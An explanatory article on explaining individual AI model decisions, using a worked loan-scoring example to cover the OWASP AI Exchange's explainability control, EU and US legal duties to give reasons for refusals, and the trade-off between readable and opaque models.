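# Explaining individual AI model decisions as a transparency control

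## What it means to explain one model decision

Explainability is the ability to say how an AI model arrived at an individual decision. The research field that studies it is called explainable AI, or XAI. Explainability is needed because banks, hospitals, employers and public authorities use models whose calculations nobody can follow by reading them, while the people who act on the output or are affected by it often want to know how the model produced it. In security management, a control is a measure that lowers a risk, and the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to threats to AI systems and the controls against them, lists explainability as one. Whether an explanation can lower a risk depends a good deal on what counts as an explanation.

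### Four questions about a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications and rejects an applicant, who asks why. There are at least four things the applicant might want to know, and answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

An applicant who was refused a loan may want to know how the bank's model works in general, including which facts about applicants it uses, which past loans the developers trained it on, and how often it is wrong. The bank could give everyone the same information about this. But that information would do little to explain why the bank refused this application, because it would be the same for applicants the bank accepted. An explanation of the refusal has to connect this applicant's own circumstances to the outcome.

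Explaining why a model refused a loan does not establish that the refusal was right. OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview* gives a wrongfully declined loan as an example of the harm that can follow because AI is always guessing and so can always be wrong. If the bank's file contains a late payment that never happened, "the late payment counted against you" accurately describes what the model did, but the refusal is still a mistake. The explanation at least lets the applicant see the mistake. OWASP's *6. AI privacy* describes a similar case, in which someone loses access to a service because their record contains a wrong phone number that is associated with fraud. An engineer who examined only the model would not find that error, because it is in the data. Even if every fact on file is true, no account of the calculation can show whether the applicant would have repaid the loan in full.

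Lastly, the applicant may want to know who answers for the refusal. In its overview, OWASP describes accountability as being able to demonstrate the measures an organisation took and the processes that led to them, and adds that an organisation needs operational traceability to reconstruct incidents. On its privacy page, OWASP asks which model made the decision about an individual, and when. This matters for a bank that retrains its model every few months, because an explanation that staff generate from the current model may not fit a refusal that an earlier version produced.

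Explainability in the strict sense is about why a particular decision came out as it did. It overlaps with three other tasks, which are describing the system, showing that the decision was correct and naming who is responsible, but a bank that explains a refusal has not completed any of them by doing so.

### A loan model in one line

A few terms are easier to fix on a model that fits in one line. A feature is one item of input to a model, such as income or, in a text, a word. The bank's model has three features, and each takes the value 1 if the statement is true of the applicant and 0 if it is not: I for a stable income, D for a high debt, L for a recent late payment. From these the model calculates a score, the number it outputs before anyone decides anything:

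approval score = 0.70 + 0.10·I − 0.20·D − 0.20·L − 0.10·D·L

The bank approves applications that score at or above a threshold of 0.50. The applicant has a stable income, a high debt and a recent late payment, so all three features are 1. The score starts at 0.70. The stable income raises it to 0.80, the high debt lowers it to 0.60, and the late payment lowers it to 0.40. The last term, which applies only to people who have both a high debt and a late payment, subtracts another 0.10. The final score is 0.30, so the bank refuses the application.

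With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applications, and one can write them all out.

| Stable income (I) | High debt (D) | Late payment (L) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | refuse |
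| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | refuse |

The table shows that explaining a score differs from explaining a decision. A stable income always adds 0.10 to the score but never changes the decision, because the bank refuses exactly those applicants who have both a high debt and a late payment, whatever their income. "Your stable income counted in your favour" is therefore true of the score but does not explain the decision. Income would affect some decisions if the bank moved the threshold to 0.55. An applicant with a high debt and no late payment would then fail without a stable income (0.50) and pass with one (0.60). The bank chooses the threshold, which does not appear in the formula but is part of the reason for every refusal.

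A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, and a local explanation describes one decision. "A high debt lowers the score" is a correct global statement about the loan model, but it does not specify how much the debt lowered the score in a given case. For an applicant with a clean payment record, the debt lowers the score by 0.20. For the refused applicant, who also has a late payment, it lowers the score by 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30. Someone who knows only the general tendency could easily tell the refused applicant the wrong figure.

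The loan model is also a readable model (called "inherently interpretable" in the literature), which means it is so simple that its own calculation serves as the explanation. Many models in use are too complex for this. They may combine hundreds of features through thousands of small decision rules, or through a neural network with millions of internal numbers. An engineer can inspect each of those numbers but won't find a reason that a person could follow. The usual recourse is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the opaque model has given its output.

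A post-hoc method faces the same problem as an analyst who cannot see the bank's loan formula and can only submit applications and read the scores. With three yes-or-no features, eight applications are enough to recover the entire table. With thirty, the table would have more than a billion rows, so the analyst has to test a selection and generalise from it, or make assumptions about the rest. The resulting explanation is a claim about the model that can be false. An explanation that consists of the model's own calculation avoids this risk, though someone can still misreport the calculation.

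Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, "We could not approve your loan because your income was insufficient." Most readers would find this plausible, because low income is a common reason for refusing credit. But it is unfaithful, because the applicant's income raised the score. The explanation "You have high debt and a late payment, and the model makes an extra deduction for people who have both" is faithful, but it may strike the applicant as odd or arbitrary.

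Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A letter that listed the debt and the late payment at 0.20 each but left out the joint deduction would contain only correct figures from the formula. But the applicant would conclude that the score would have been 0.50 without the late payment, when it would have been 0.60. The omission is easy to miss because the shortened version reads better. Judging an explanation's faithfulness requires comparing it with the model, not just reading it.

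### The OWASP AI Exchange and its entry on explainability

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. Rob van der Veer, lead author of the ISO/IEC 5338 standard on the AI lifecycle, founded its AI Exchange in 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide". It took its present name a year later and became an OWASP flagship project in March 2025. According to the overview, OWASP has more than 170 experts in the authors' group, who continually edit over 300 pages of material in the open, and anyone may reuse the text without credit. The project also describes the Exchange there as representing the consensus on AI security and privacy, but it is not a formal standard. Its contributors have supplied about 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security, and about as many to a draft European standard for the EU's AI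 Act. The Exchange defines AI broadly enough to include a linear regression function or a lookup table based on statistics, so the bank's one-line formula falls within its scope.

OWASP lists this control as #EXPLAINABILITY in *1. General controls*. Its category is "runtime AI engineer control", which makes it a task for AI engineers while the system is in use. The four-sentence entry claims three benefits. Explaining individual decisions can help in "gaining user trust in the model". It can sometimes also prevent overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, for instance by letting users see that the "reasoning" is simple or contains errors. Explanations of how a model works can also help security assessors evaluate its risks. As evidence, OWASP links to a Stanford article on explainability and overreliance.

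These claims are modestly worded ("can aid", "in some cases"), but the two benefits can conflict more than the short paragraph suggests. More trust is a benefit only where the model deserves it. If an explanation makes a loan officer more confident in every output, including the mistaken ones, it increases both user trust and overreliance. The mechanism OWASP describes prevents overreliance by giving the officer grounds for doubt. An officer who sees that the model's input shows only whether a debt is "high", not its size or purpose, may well review the file again. To deliver both benefits, explanations would have to raise trust in good decisions and lower it in bad ones, and whether they do is an empirical question.

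OWASP defines the control in terms of individual decisions, but in the same paragraph it says that security assessors benefit from an explanation of how a model works, which is a global explanation. Local and global explanations can support each other. For example, an assessor who reads a few hundred local explanations may discover that income is never the deciding factor in the bank's model. But a screen that explains single refusals does not necessarily give the assessor the benefit OWASP describes.

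The entry does not mention the refused applicant. Its "user" is most naturally somebody who relies on the model's output, such as the loan officer. OWASP's overview page describes explainability as sharing information that helps users validate correctness, by explaining how a specific result was calculated, and adds that it can help them "understand what needs to change to get a different outcome". The refused applicant would care about this last purpose, but it is missing from the control that an engineer would look up.

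OWASP's entry for #EXPLAINABILITY also lacks instructions on how to implement the control. Its entry for #CONTINUOUS VALIDATION, the control of repeatedly testing a model's behaviour against a test set, includes an objective, conditions of applicability, implementation advice, guidance on how much risk the control removes, a list of limitations and references to standards. #EXPLAINABILITY has none of these. The neighbouring entry on testing for unwanted bias is equally short, and OWASP explains there that the details fall outside a security guide. An engineer who starts from #EXPLAINABILITY still will not learn which method to use, how to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one, or when to do without an explanation.

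The entry has not developed over time either. The May 2024 version of OWASP's *1. General controls* already contained the same paragraph word for word, under the older category "runtime data science control". The entry is also the same in the August 2026 version and the text current in October 2026. In both, #EXPLAINABILITY belongs to a group of controls that limit the effects of unwanted model behaviour, whether an attack or an ordinary engineering mistake caused it.

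The runtime category deserves some caution, because OWASP also connects #EXPLAINABILITY to the design stage. Its overview maps controls to the guidelines for secure AI development issued jointly by the British and American cybersecurity agencies, NCSC and CISA. #EXPLAINABILITY appears under making it easy for users to do the right things, which fits a runtime control, and under weighing security benefits and trade-offs when selecting a model, which is a design-stage task. The second placement seems more consequential for the bank, because once it has bought an opaque model, its engineers can only add post-hoc explanations.

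### Informing people about a system

The Exchange has a separate control, #AI TRANSPARENCY, which OWASP classes as a governance and runtime control. It involves telling users about the AI system's properties so that they can adjust how much they rely on it, what data they send it and what other precautions they take. The properties OWASP lists include roughly how the model works, the training approach, the type and source of the data, the expected accuracy and robustness of the output, and any remaining risks. In its simplest form, the control is telling people that an AI model is involved. Unlike the #EXPLAINABILITY entry, this one has grown. OWASP's May 2024 version covered the model's rough workings, the training process, and the expected accuracy and reliability, while the data and the remaining security risks were added later.

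According to OWASP, transparency provides abstract information about the system and is therefore "something else than explainability of model decisions". For the bank, a workable test is whether the text would change if the applicant changed. A notice that the model considers income, debt and payment history, that it learned from earlier loans, and that it misjudges a certain share of applicants would be the same for somebody with a score of 0.80 as for somebody with 0.30, so it implements #AI TRANSPARENCY. The sum that ends in 0.30 implements #EXPLAINABILITY because it depends on the applicant.

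The two controls are less separate for a readable model than OWASP's wording implies. If the bank published its formula and threshold, any applicant who knew the three facts on file could work out a complete local explanation, so the same general information would satisfy both controls. However, OWASP asks only for the "rough working" of the model, from which nobody could derive a score, and another control, #DISCRETE, weighs against fuller disclosure because it keeps technical details from attackers. An opaque model offers hardly any such shortcut. The refused applicant would learn nothing from a complete description of a large neural network, so the bank has to produce the system notice and the explanation separately.

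### Explainability under the heading of transparency

The Exchange's privacy page includes explainability under transparency, although the material discussed so far suggests that it is not a transparency control. Section 4 of that page, titled "Transparency" in the June 2026 copy, covers privacy notices, European and American rules on explaining automated decisions, and the needs of people inside the organisation. OWASP says that developers, internal auditors, privacy engineers and domain experts should be able to understand models and datasets, which typically requires model documentation, dataset transparency, traceability and explainability. Model documentation and dataset transparency correspond roughly to what #AI TRANSPARENCY covers, while traceability and explainability concern individual decisions.

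OWASP's privacy page also names four methods for making black-box models more explainable: LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single input; SHAP, which divides the score among the features; counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the decision; and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the input. All four are post-hoc. The page doesn't explain how to choose among them, but it is more specific about methods than #EXPLAINABILITY is.

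The two arrangements are consistent, because "transparency" has a narrower meaning as a security control than as a privacy principle. The security control covers general information about a system. The privacy principle means, roughly, that people can find out what an organisation does with data about them, including the decisions it makes about them. OWASP comes close to saying this in its overview, where it remarks that explainability can support users "to get transparency".

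The double meaning can cause trouble in practice. OWASP's #CHECK COMPLIANCE control includes a regulatory map, a table that matches legal obligations with the relevant controls. One row, "Transparency & automated decisions", covers, among other provisions, Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, on automated decisions about individuals. That row lists #AI TRANSPARENCY and #OVERSIGHT (the supervision of model behaviour by people or rules) but not #EXPLAINABILITY, although the privacy page links the same article to meaningful information about the logic involved in a decision.

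By October 2026 OWASP had added a procedure for keeping compliance records to the same entry. Under this procedure, an organisation links each requirement to its risk, a control for that risk, the control's owner and evidence that the control works. If a compliance officer at the bank filled in this record from the map, they would enter the system notice and the oversight arrangements. The record would look complete, but nobody would be responsible for explaining a refusal to the person concerned. The gap is probably unintentional, since the document changes quickly, and an organisation can close it by adding #EXPLAINABILITY to the row.

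Explainability is a transparency control in the broad sense used on the privacy page, because it shows how a single decision came about to someone who could not otherwise see it. Like #AI TRANSPARENCY, it works only through its readers. Withholding a permission from a model stops an unwanted action whether or not anyone is watching, whereas explaining the refused loan leaves the score at 0.30 and the refusal in force. The risk goes down if the applicant notices the false entry and objects, the loan officer reopens the file, or an assessor recognises a weakness in the model, so the explanation has to contain something each of them can use.

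## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must say

The bank has to decide who will read an explanation before it chooses a method for producing one, because an explanation that helps one reader act on a model's decision can be useless to another. A refused applicant can do little with a table of model weights, and a polite letter is little help to an engineer looking for a fault.

Not every output needs an explanation. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, contrasts software that sorts employees' handwritten feedback forms with software that sorts risks at a security checkpoint. It sees less need to put extensive resources into interpretability where a model is not safety-critical, does not directly affect people's lives and does not process sensitive social data. A loan decision directly affects someone's life, and at least five kinds of reader may have questions about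 it.

### Five readers of the same refusal

The applicant wants to know what in their file led to the refusal and whether they can do anything about it. A useful answer includes the few facts that decided the case, as the bank recorded them, and a contact for correcting any that are wrong. A false reason would do the most harm. If the bank blames the applicant's income, the applicant may spend months looking for a better-paid job and then apply again with the same debt and the same late payment, and the model will again output 0.30. If the late payment was recorded in error, the applicant will also have no reason to look for the mistake.

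The loan officer who reviews the refusal has to decide whether to follow the model, and so needs to see how much each fact counted, how far the score is from the threshold, and what the model did not take into account. The distance alone can mislead. The applicant's score is 0.20 below the threshold, which may look like a clear refusal, but correcting one false entry about a late payment would raise it by 0.30 and reverse the decision. The greatest danger is that a convincing explanation leads the officer to rely too heavily on a wrong output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a similar risk for a clinician who uses an explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and who may rely on the model for the wrong reasons if the explanation is unfaithful. The ICO advises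 organisations that use post-hoc tools to tell their staff and the people affected that such tools do not give a full picture of an opaque model.

Developers usually look at a single decision because somebody has reported it as wrong. They want to know which part of the model or the data produced the error, and how many other cases it affects. They need the whole calculation, including the input as the model received it, the model version, and any terms that combine several features. Suppose the bank finds that people with both a high debt and a late payment repay more often than the model predicts. The fault may well lie in the joint deduction of 0.10. If an explanation split this amount between the separate deductions for debt and late payment, the developer would change the wrong weights, and applicants with only one of the two problems would get different scores for no good reason. Shanklin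 and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error in this way and misdirect the repair.

A security assessor cares less about this applicant than about what a dishonest one could do. In the bank's model, forging proof of a stable income would not change the refusal at a threshold of 0.50, but removing one late payment from the record would turn it into an approval. The assessor would therefore ask who can alter the payment record. The assessor needs a global account of the model, or local explanations of many applications, including unusual ones. The worst outcome is false reassurance. If an attacker has planted a backdoor, so that a rare pattern in the input switches the model's output, a thousand accurate explanations of ordinary applications will not reveal it.

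An auditor or a court asks whether the bank's stated reasons produced the decision, and whether the law allowed them. The bank must supply evidence that others can check: the input, the model version, the score, the threshold in force that day, and the text sent to the applicant. The ICO also recommends recording every model update and its effect on the outputs. Without such records, staff may use the current system to explain an old refusal. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.55 in spring and lowered it again in summer, an applicant refused in spring with a score of 0.50 would show as approved in an autumn rerun.

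The bank needs two documents, a short text for the applicant and a complete record for the court. It can draw both from the same stored data, and European data protection law is more or less written on the assumption that it will.

### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least contest the decision, give their point of view, and demand that a human intervene.

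The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the OWASP AI Exchange links to Article 22, appears in Articles 13, 14 and 15. These articles differ in when the bank must provide the information. Under Article 13, the bank must provide it unprompted when it collects data from the applicant. Article 14 covers data the bank gets from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. Under Article 15, the applicant can ask for the information, including after a refusal. A privacy notice written before anyone applied cannot contain the reasons for a particular refusal, so in practice applicants get explanations of individual decisions through Article 15.

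The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, only in recital 71 of the regulation's preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, nevertheless found a right to an explanation in Article 15.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she went to court again.

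The Viennese court appointed an expert to determine what information the company owed CK. The expert said the company had to disclose at least the data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to give CK a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

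The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides how and why to process personal data, must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the specific result. The explanation must also be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. For the same reason, having a complicated model does not exempt a controller from the duty to explain.

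For profiling like that in CK's case, the Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the Court said only that a national court could accept it, so a bank should not assume that one such statement will always be enough. The English text of the judgment says that the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release that does not bind the Court, adds that they must understand how the controller used those data.

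The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. In CK's case, the Court of Justice said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the actual profile, if there was one, and why that profile differed from the result it had given her. But the Court did not say that CK must receive enough material to recalculate her score. Article 15 separately gives her access to her personal data, so she can check whether they are correct, but she may need an authority or a court to check the calculation.

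Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. According to the Court of Justice, a company that wants to withhold information on this ground, or because it contains other people's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

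A full account of the bank's decision therefore has to exist somewhere, even if the applicant receives only one page. A bank that buys a model from a vendor who won't disclose how it works could have nothing to hand over. If the bank buys only the score, part of the duty may shift to the company that calculates it. In CK's case, the duty fell on that company, although the phone operator had refused the contract.

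### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR rules are clearest for decisions that no human takes part in. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a loan officer makes the decision after reading a model's score. It covers a decision that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The relevant systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. They include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not systems that detect financial fraud.

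The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The bank would have to say whether the officer could depart from the score, and name the debt and the late payment. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a customer refused entirely by machine would mainly rely on the GDPR.

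The Act originally applied Article 86 from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is one of the Act's remedies and is outside the chapter that contains those duties, so postponing them does not by itself postpone the right to an explanation. A lender could argue that the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and that the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. Relying on that argument would be unwise, particularly since the lender needs much the same explanation to comply with the GDPR.

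### What US credit law requires

Under American credit law, a lender's duty to give reasons arises when it refuses an application, whether a person or a model made the decision. The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant in writing. If the lender refuses, the notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them within 60 days, in which case the lender has another 30 days to answer.

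The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness; the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. If an application passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from that person's review. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders may select the reasons by any of several methods, including comparisons with the average points of other applicants.

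These rules call for less detail than the OWASP AI Exchange suggests when it says that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires "detailed explanations" of algorithmic refusals. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender need not say how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". The bank in the example might therefore comply by naming the debt and the late payment, without mentioning the extra deduction for having both.

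The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) addressed whether lenders could rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when none of those reasons was accurate or specific. American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reported that, according to the CFPB, reasons that are too broad or vague do not comply.

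The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents (*Withdrawn Guidance*). This removed the bureau's published reading of the regulation but left the regulation itself in place. In August 2026 the official commentary still required lenders to describe accurately the factors they had scored. A lender that cannot identify those factors cannot describe them, so the main point of the 2022 circular still follows from the commentary. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), by the law firm Venable, warns that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance. It suggests that lenders document how their policies follow from the law itself.

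In April 2026 the CFPB published a broad revision of Regulation B. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists core changes to liability for neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special-purpose credit programmes. The list does not include any change to the duty to give reasons. A lawsuit against the revision was still under way in August 2026, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

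In an unconfirmed report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 in May 2026 with much the same message as its 2022 circular. The number and content are so similar to those of the 2022 circular, which has been withdrawn, that Liput may have confused the two. A lender should check with the bureau before citing the new one.

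### Two letters to the refused applicant

The bank could write to the applicant as follows:

> Thank you for your application. We assessed it with an automated system that considers income, debt and payment history. Unfortunately, your application did not reach the score our lending policy requires, so we cannot offer you a loan.

Everything in this letter is true, but the applicant learns almost nothing about their own case. The sentence about income, debt and payment history belongs in the general notice about the system. The only reasons the letter gives are a missed score and an internal policy, and both are insufficient under Regulation B. The letter would not satisfy the GDPR either, because the applicant cannot tell which of their data led to the result. Because income is listed first, they may well guess that theirs was too low, although it was the only one of the three factors that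 counted in their favour.

An adequate letter, with invented dates and amounts, could read:

> We refused your application of 14 September. An automated system made this decision. Two facts in your file led to the refusal. You have debts of 24,000 euros, and we treat anything above 20,000 euros as high. Your file also shows a late payment in June, which a credit bureau reported to us (name and address below). Our system lowers the score for each fact and lowers it further when both apply. If only one had applied, we would have approved your application. Your stable income counted in your favour but did not change the result. If either entry is wrong, you can send us evidence, and we will correct the entry and assess your application again. You can also tell us why you disagree with the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

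An auditor can check this letter against the table of the model's eight possible outcomes. Checking the same statements for an opaque model would take more work, because the bank would first have to test whether its explanation matched the model.

The letter gives the amounts, the date and the source of the late payment, so the applicant can spot a false entry and know where it came from. It leaves out the weights and the score of 0.30, which would not help them decide what to do next. The bank should keep both on record in case an authority or a court asks for them. The sentence about approval refers only to the September application, and the bank should not present it as a promise about the next one.

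An American bank would have to add its address, the standard notice about discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises it, along with separate disclosures if it had used a credit report. It could probably shorten the reasons to "level of debt" and "recent late payment". But then the applicant would not learn that they could have got the loan with only one of these problems. They might not apply again because they could not pay off the debt, even though the late payment was a mistake they could have corrected.

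## Choosing between a readable model and an explained black box

How easily an auditor can check the bank's letters depends on which model the bank chooses before anyone applies for a loan. The bank can use a readable model, or it can use an opaque one, often called a black box, and attach a post-hoc explanation to each decision. Readable models make the letters easier to check, but some opaque models predict better, and very few readable models exist for some kinds of data.

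### Reading a decision off a readable model

A points scorecard gives each fact about a person a fixed number of points and adds them up. The loan model would be one if it did not have the joint deduction for applicants with both a high debt and a late payment. Without that term, the formula is:

approval score = 0.70 + 0.10·I − 0.20·D − 0.20·L

The best possible applicant, with a stable income and neither problem, scores 0.80. The refused applicant scores 0.40, having lost 0.20 for the debt and 0.20 for the late payment. These deductions are the same for everyone, so a loan officer can check them by hand. Dropping the joint deduction doesn't change any of the eight decisions at the threshold of 0.50. It only raises the two refused scores by 0.10, which would matter if the bank moved the threshold or used the score to set interest rates.

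Even here, the reasons depend on comparing the applicant with the best case. Suppose that 80% of applicants have a stable income, 50% have high debt and 10% have a late payment, so the average score is 0.66. Compared with that average, the refused applicant loses 0.10 for the debt and 0.18 for the late payment, and gains 0.02 for income. The late payment is now the main reason, because few other applicants have one. Both accounts are faithful to the formula, so the bank has to choose a reference input, use it consistently and record it.

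Some scorecards also convert points into a probability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It has five entries, each of which adds or subtracts one point. Going from 1 point to 2 raises the predicted risk from 50.0% to 73.1%, but going from 3 to 4 raises it only from 88.1% to 95.3%. An entry's effect on the probability therefore depends on the person's other entries, even though its points are the same for everyone.

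A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Two questions reproduce all of the bank's decisions: does the applicant have high debt, and if so, is there a recent late payment? The explanation is the applicant's path through the tree, and it needs no reference input. The order of the questions can affect which reasons an applicant gets. If the tree starts with debt, the bank approves anyone with low debt without looking at their payment record. If the tree starts with payments, the bank approves anyone with a clean record without looking at their debt. The tree also has no score, so the officer cannot see how close a case was.

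Trees are readable only while they are small. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, limited theirs to six levels of questions, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Rudin describes a way to put a price on size. The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

With λ at 0.01, a term stays in the model only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The bank's joint deduction never changes a decision, so it would drop out of the model at any positive λ.

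An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature. The bank's scorecard gives a debt of 20,100 euros the same points as one of 200,000, but different points from one of 19,900. A curve might subtract 0.08 at 10,000 euros, 0.17 at the applicant's 24,000 and 0.25 at 60,000. To explain a decision, the officer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds up the heights. Every scorecard is a special case of an additive model, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out.

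The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed by Microsoft Research, is an additive model that learns its curves from data by adding up many small decision trees. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it gives exact local explanations because its output is the sum of the contributions. An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features, so it could learn the bank's joint deduction. An accurate explanation would then list that deduction as joint.

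### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. If an explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, she reasons, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader cannot tell which cases are wrong.

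An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that the tool depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS never used race.

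This argument is strongest against a simplified copy of an entire model. An explanation of one decision can omit most of the model and still be true. If the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan without the late payment, it can confirm this by rerunning the model with the late payment removed from the applicant's record, however opaque the model is. So a post-hoc explanation can be correct, but someone has to check it. A later section covers how to do this.

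Rudin also points out practical risks. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, and she calculates that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With independent errors the figure is about 73%, compared with 3% for a card with three entries. This is an argument against long forms, since a readable model with 130 entries would have the same problem. Her other example is more specific to opacity. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but many may not know that COMPAS leaves it out. They could see this at once in a readable model.

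Rudin's most disputed claim is that readable models need not be less accurate. She calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth where the data are structured and the features meaningful. In Florida data, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably.

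However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Rudin herself writes that experts designed it by hand, without standard machine learning, and that it would be readable if its owner published it. Outperforming it is little evidence that a readable model can match the best opaque models available to a bank today.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

Benchmarks on tabular data (rows of cases and columns of features, like the bank's) now allow a better comparison. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 real datasets. It ranks methods by Elo, a rating from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. It also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the tested method's, averaged over all datasets.

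In that first round, the EBM had an Elo of 1292 and an improvability of 14.4%. The leader, a neural network called RealMLP, had an Elo of 1569 and an improvability of 6.4%. With a 277-point Elo lead, RealMLP should do better than the EBM on about five datasets out of six.

The gap has since widened. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce a later version of the leaderboard, with 99 entries, in *TabAbax*. Their company makes one of the competing models, but none of the four below.

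| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability, all 51 datasets | Improvability, 38 classification datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1957 | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1411 | 17.1% | 19.3% |
| EBM | additive model | 1254 | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Linear | linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 32.1% |

For yes-or-no predictions, the benchmark measures error by how often a model ranks a pair of cases wrongly. Suppose an EBM ranks a borrower who repays above one who defaults in 80% of pairs. Cutting its error by 22.1% would raise that to about 84%. The 22.1% is the gap between the EBM and whichever of the 99 entries did best on each dataset, which nobody can know in advance. The gap between the EBM and LightGBM, the kind of opaque model that many organisations already use, is much smaller. The EBM in the table combines several EBMs. A single tuned configuration does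 slightly worse, with an Elo of 1220.

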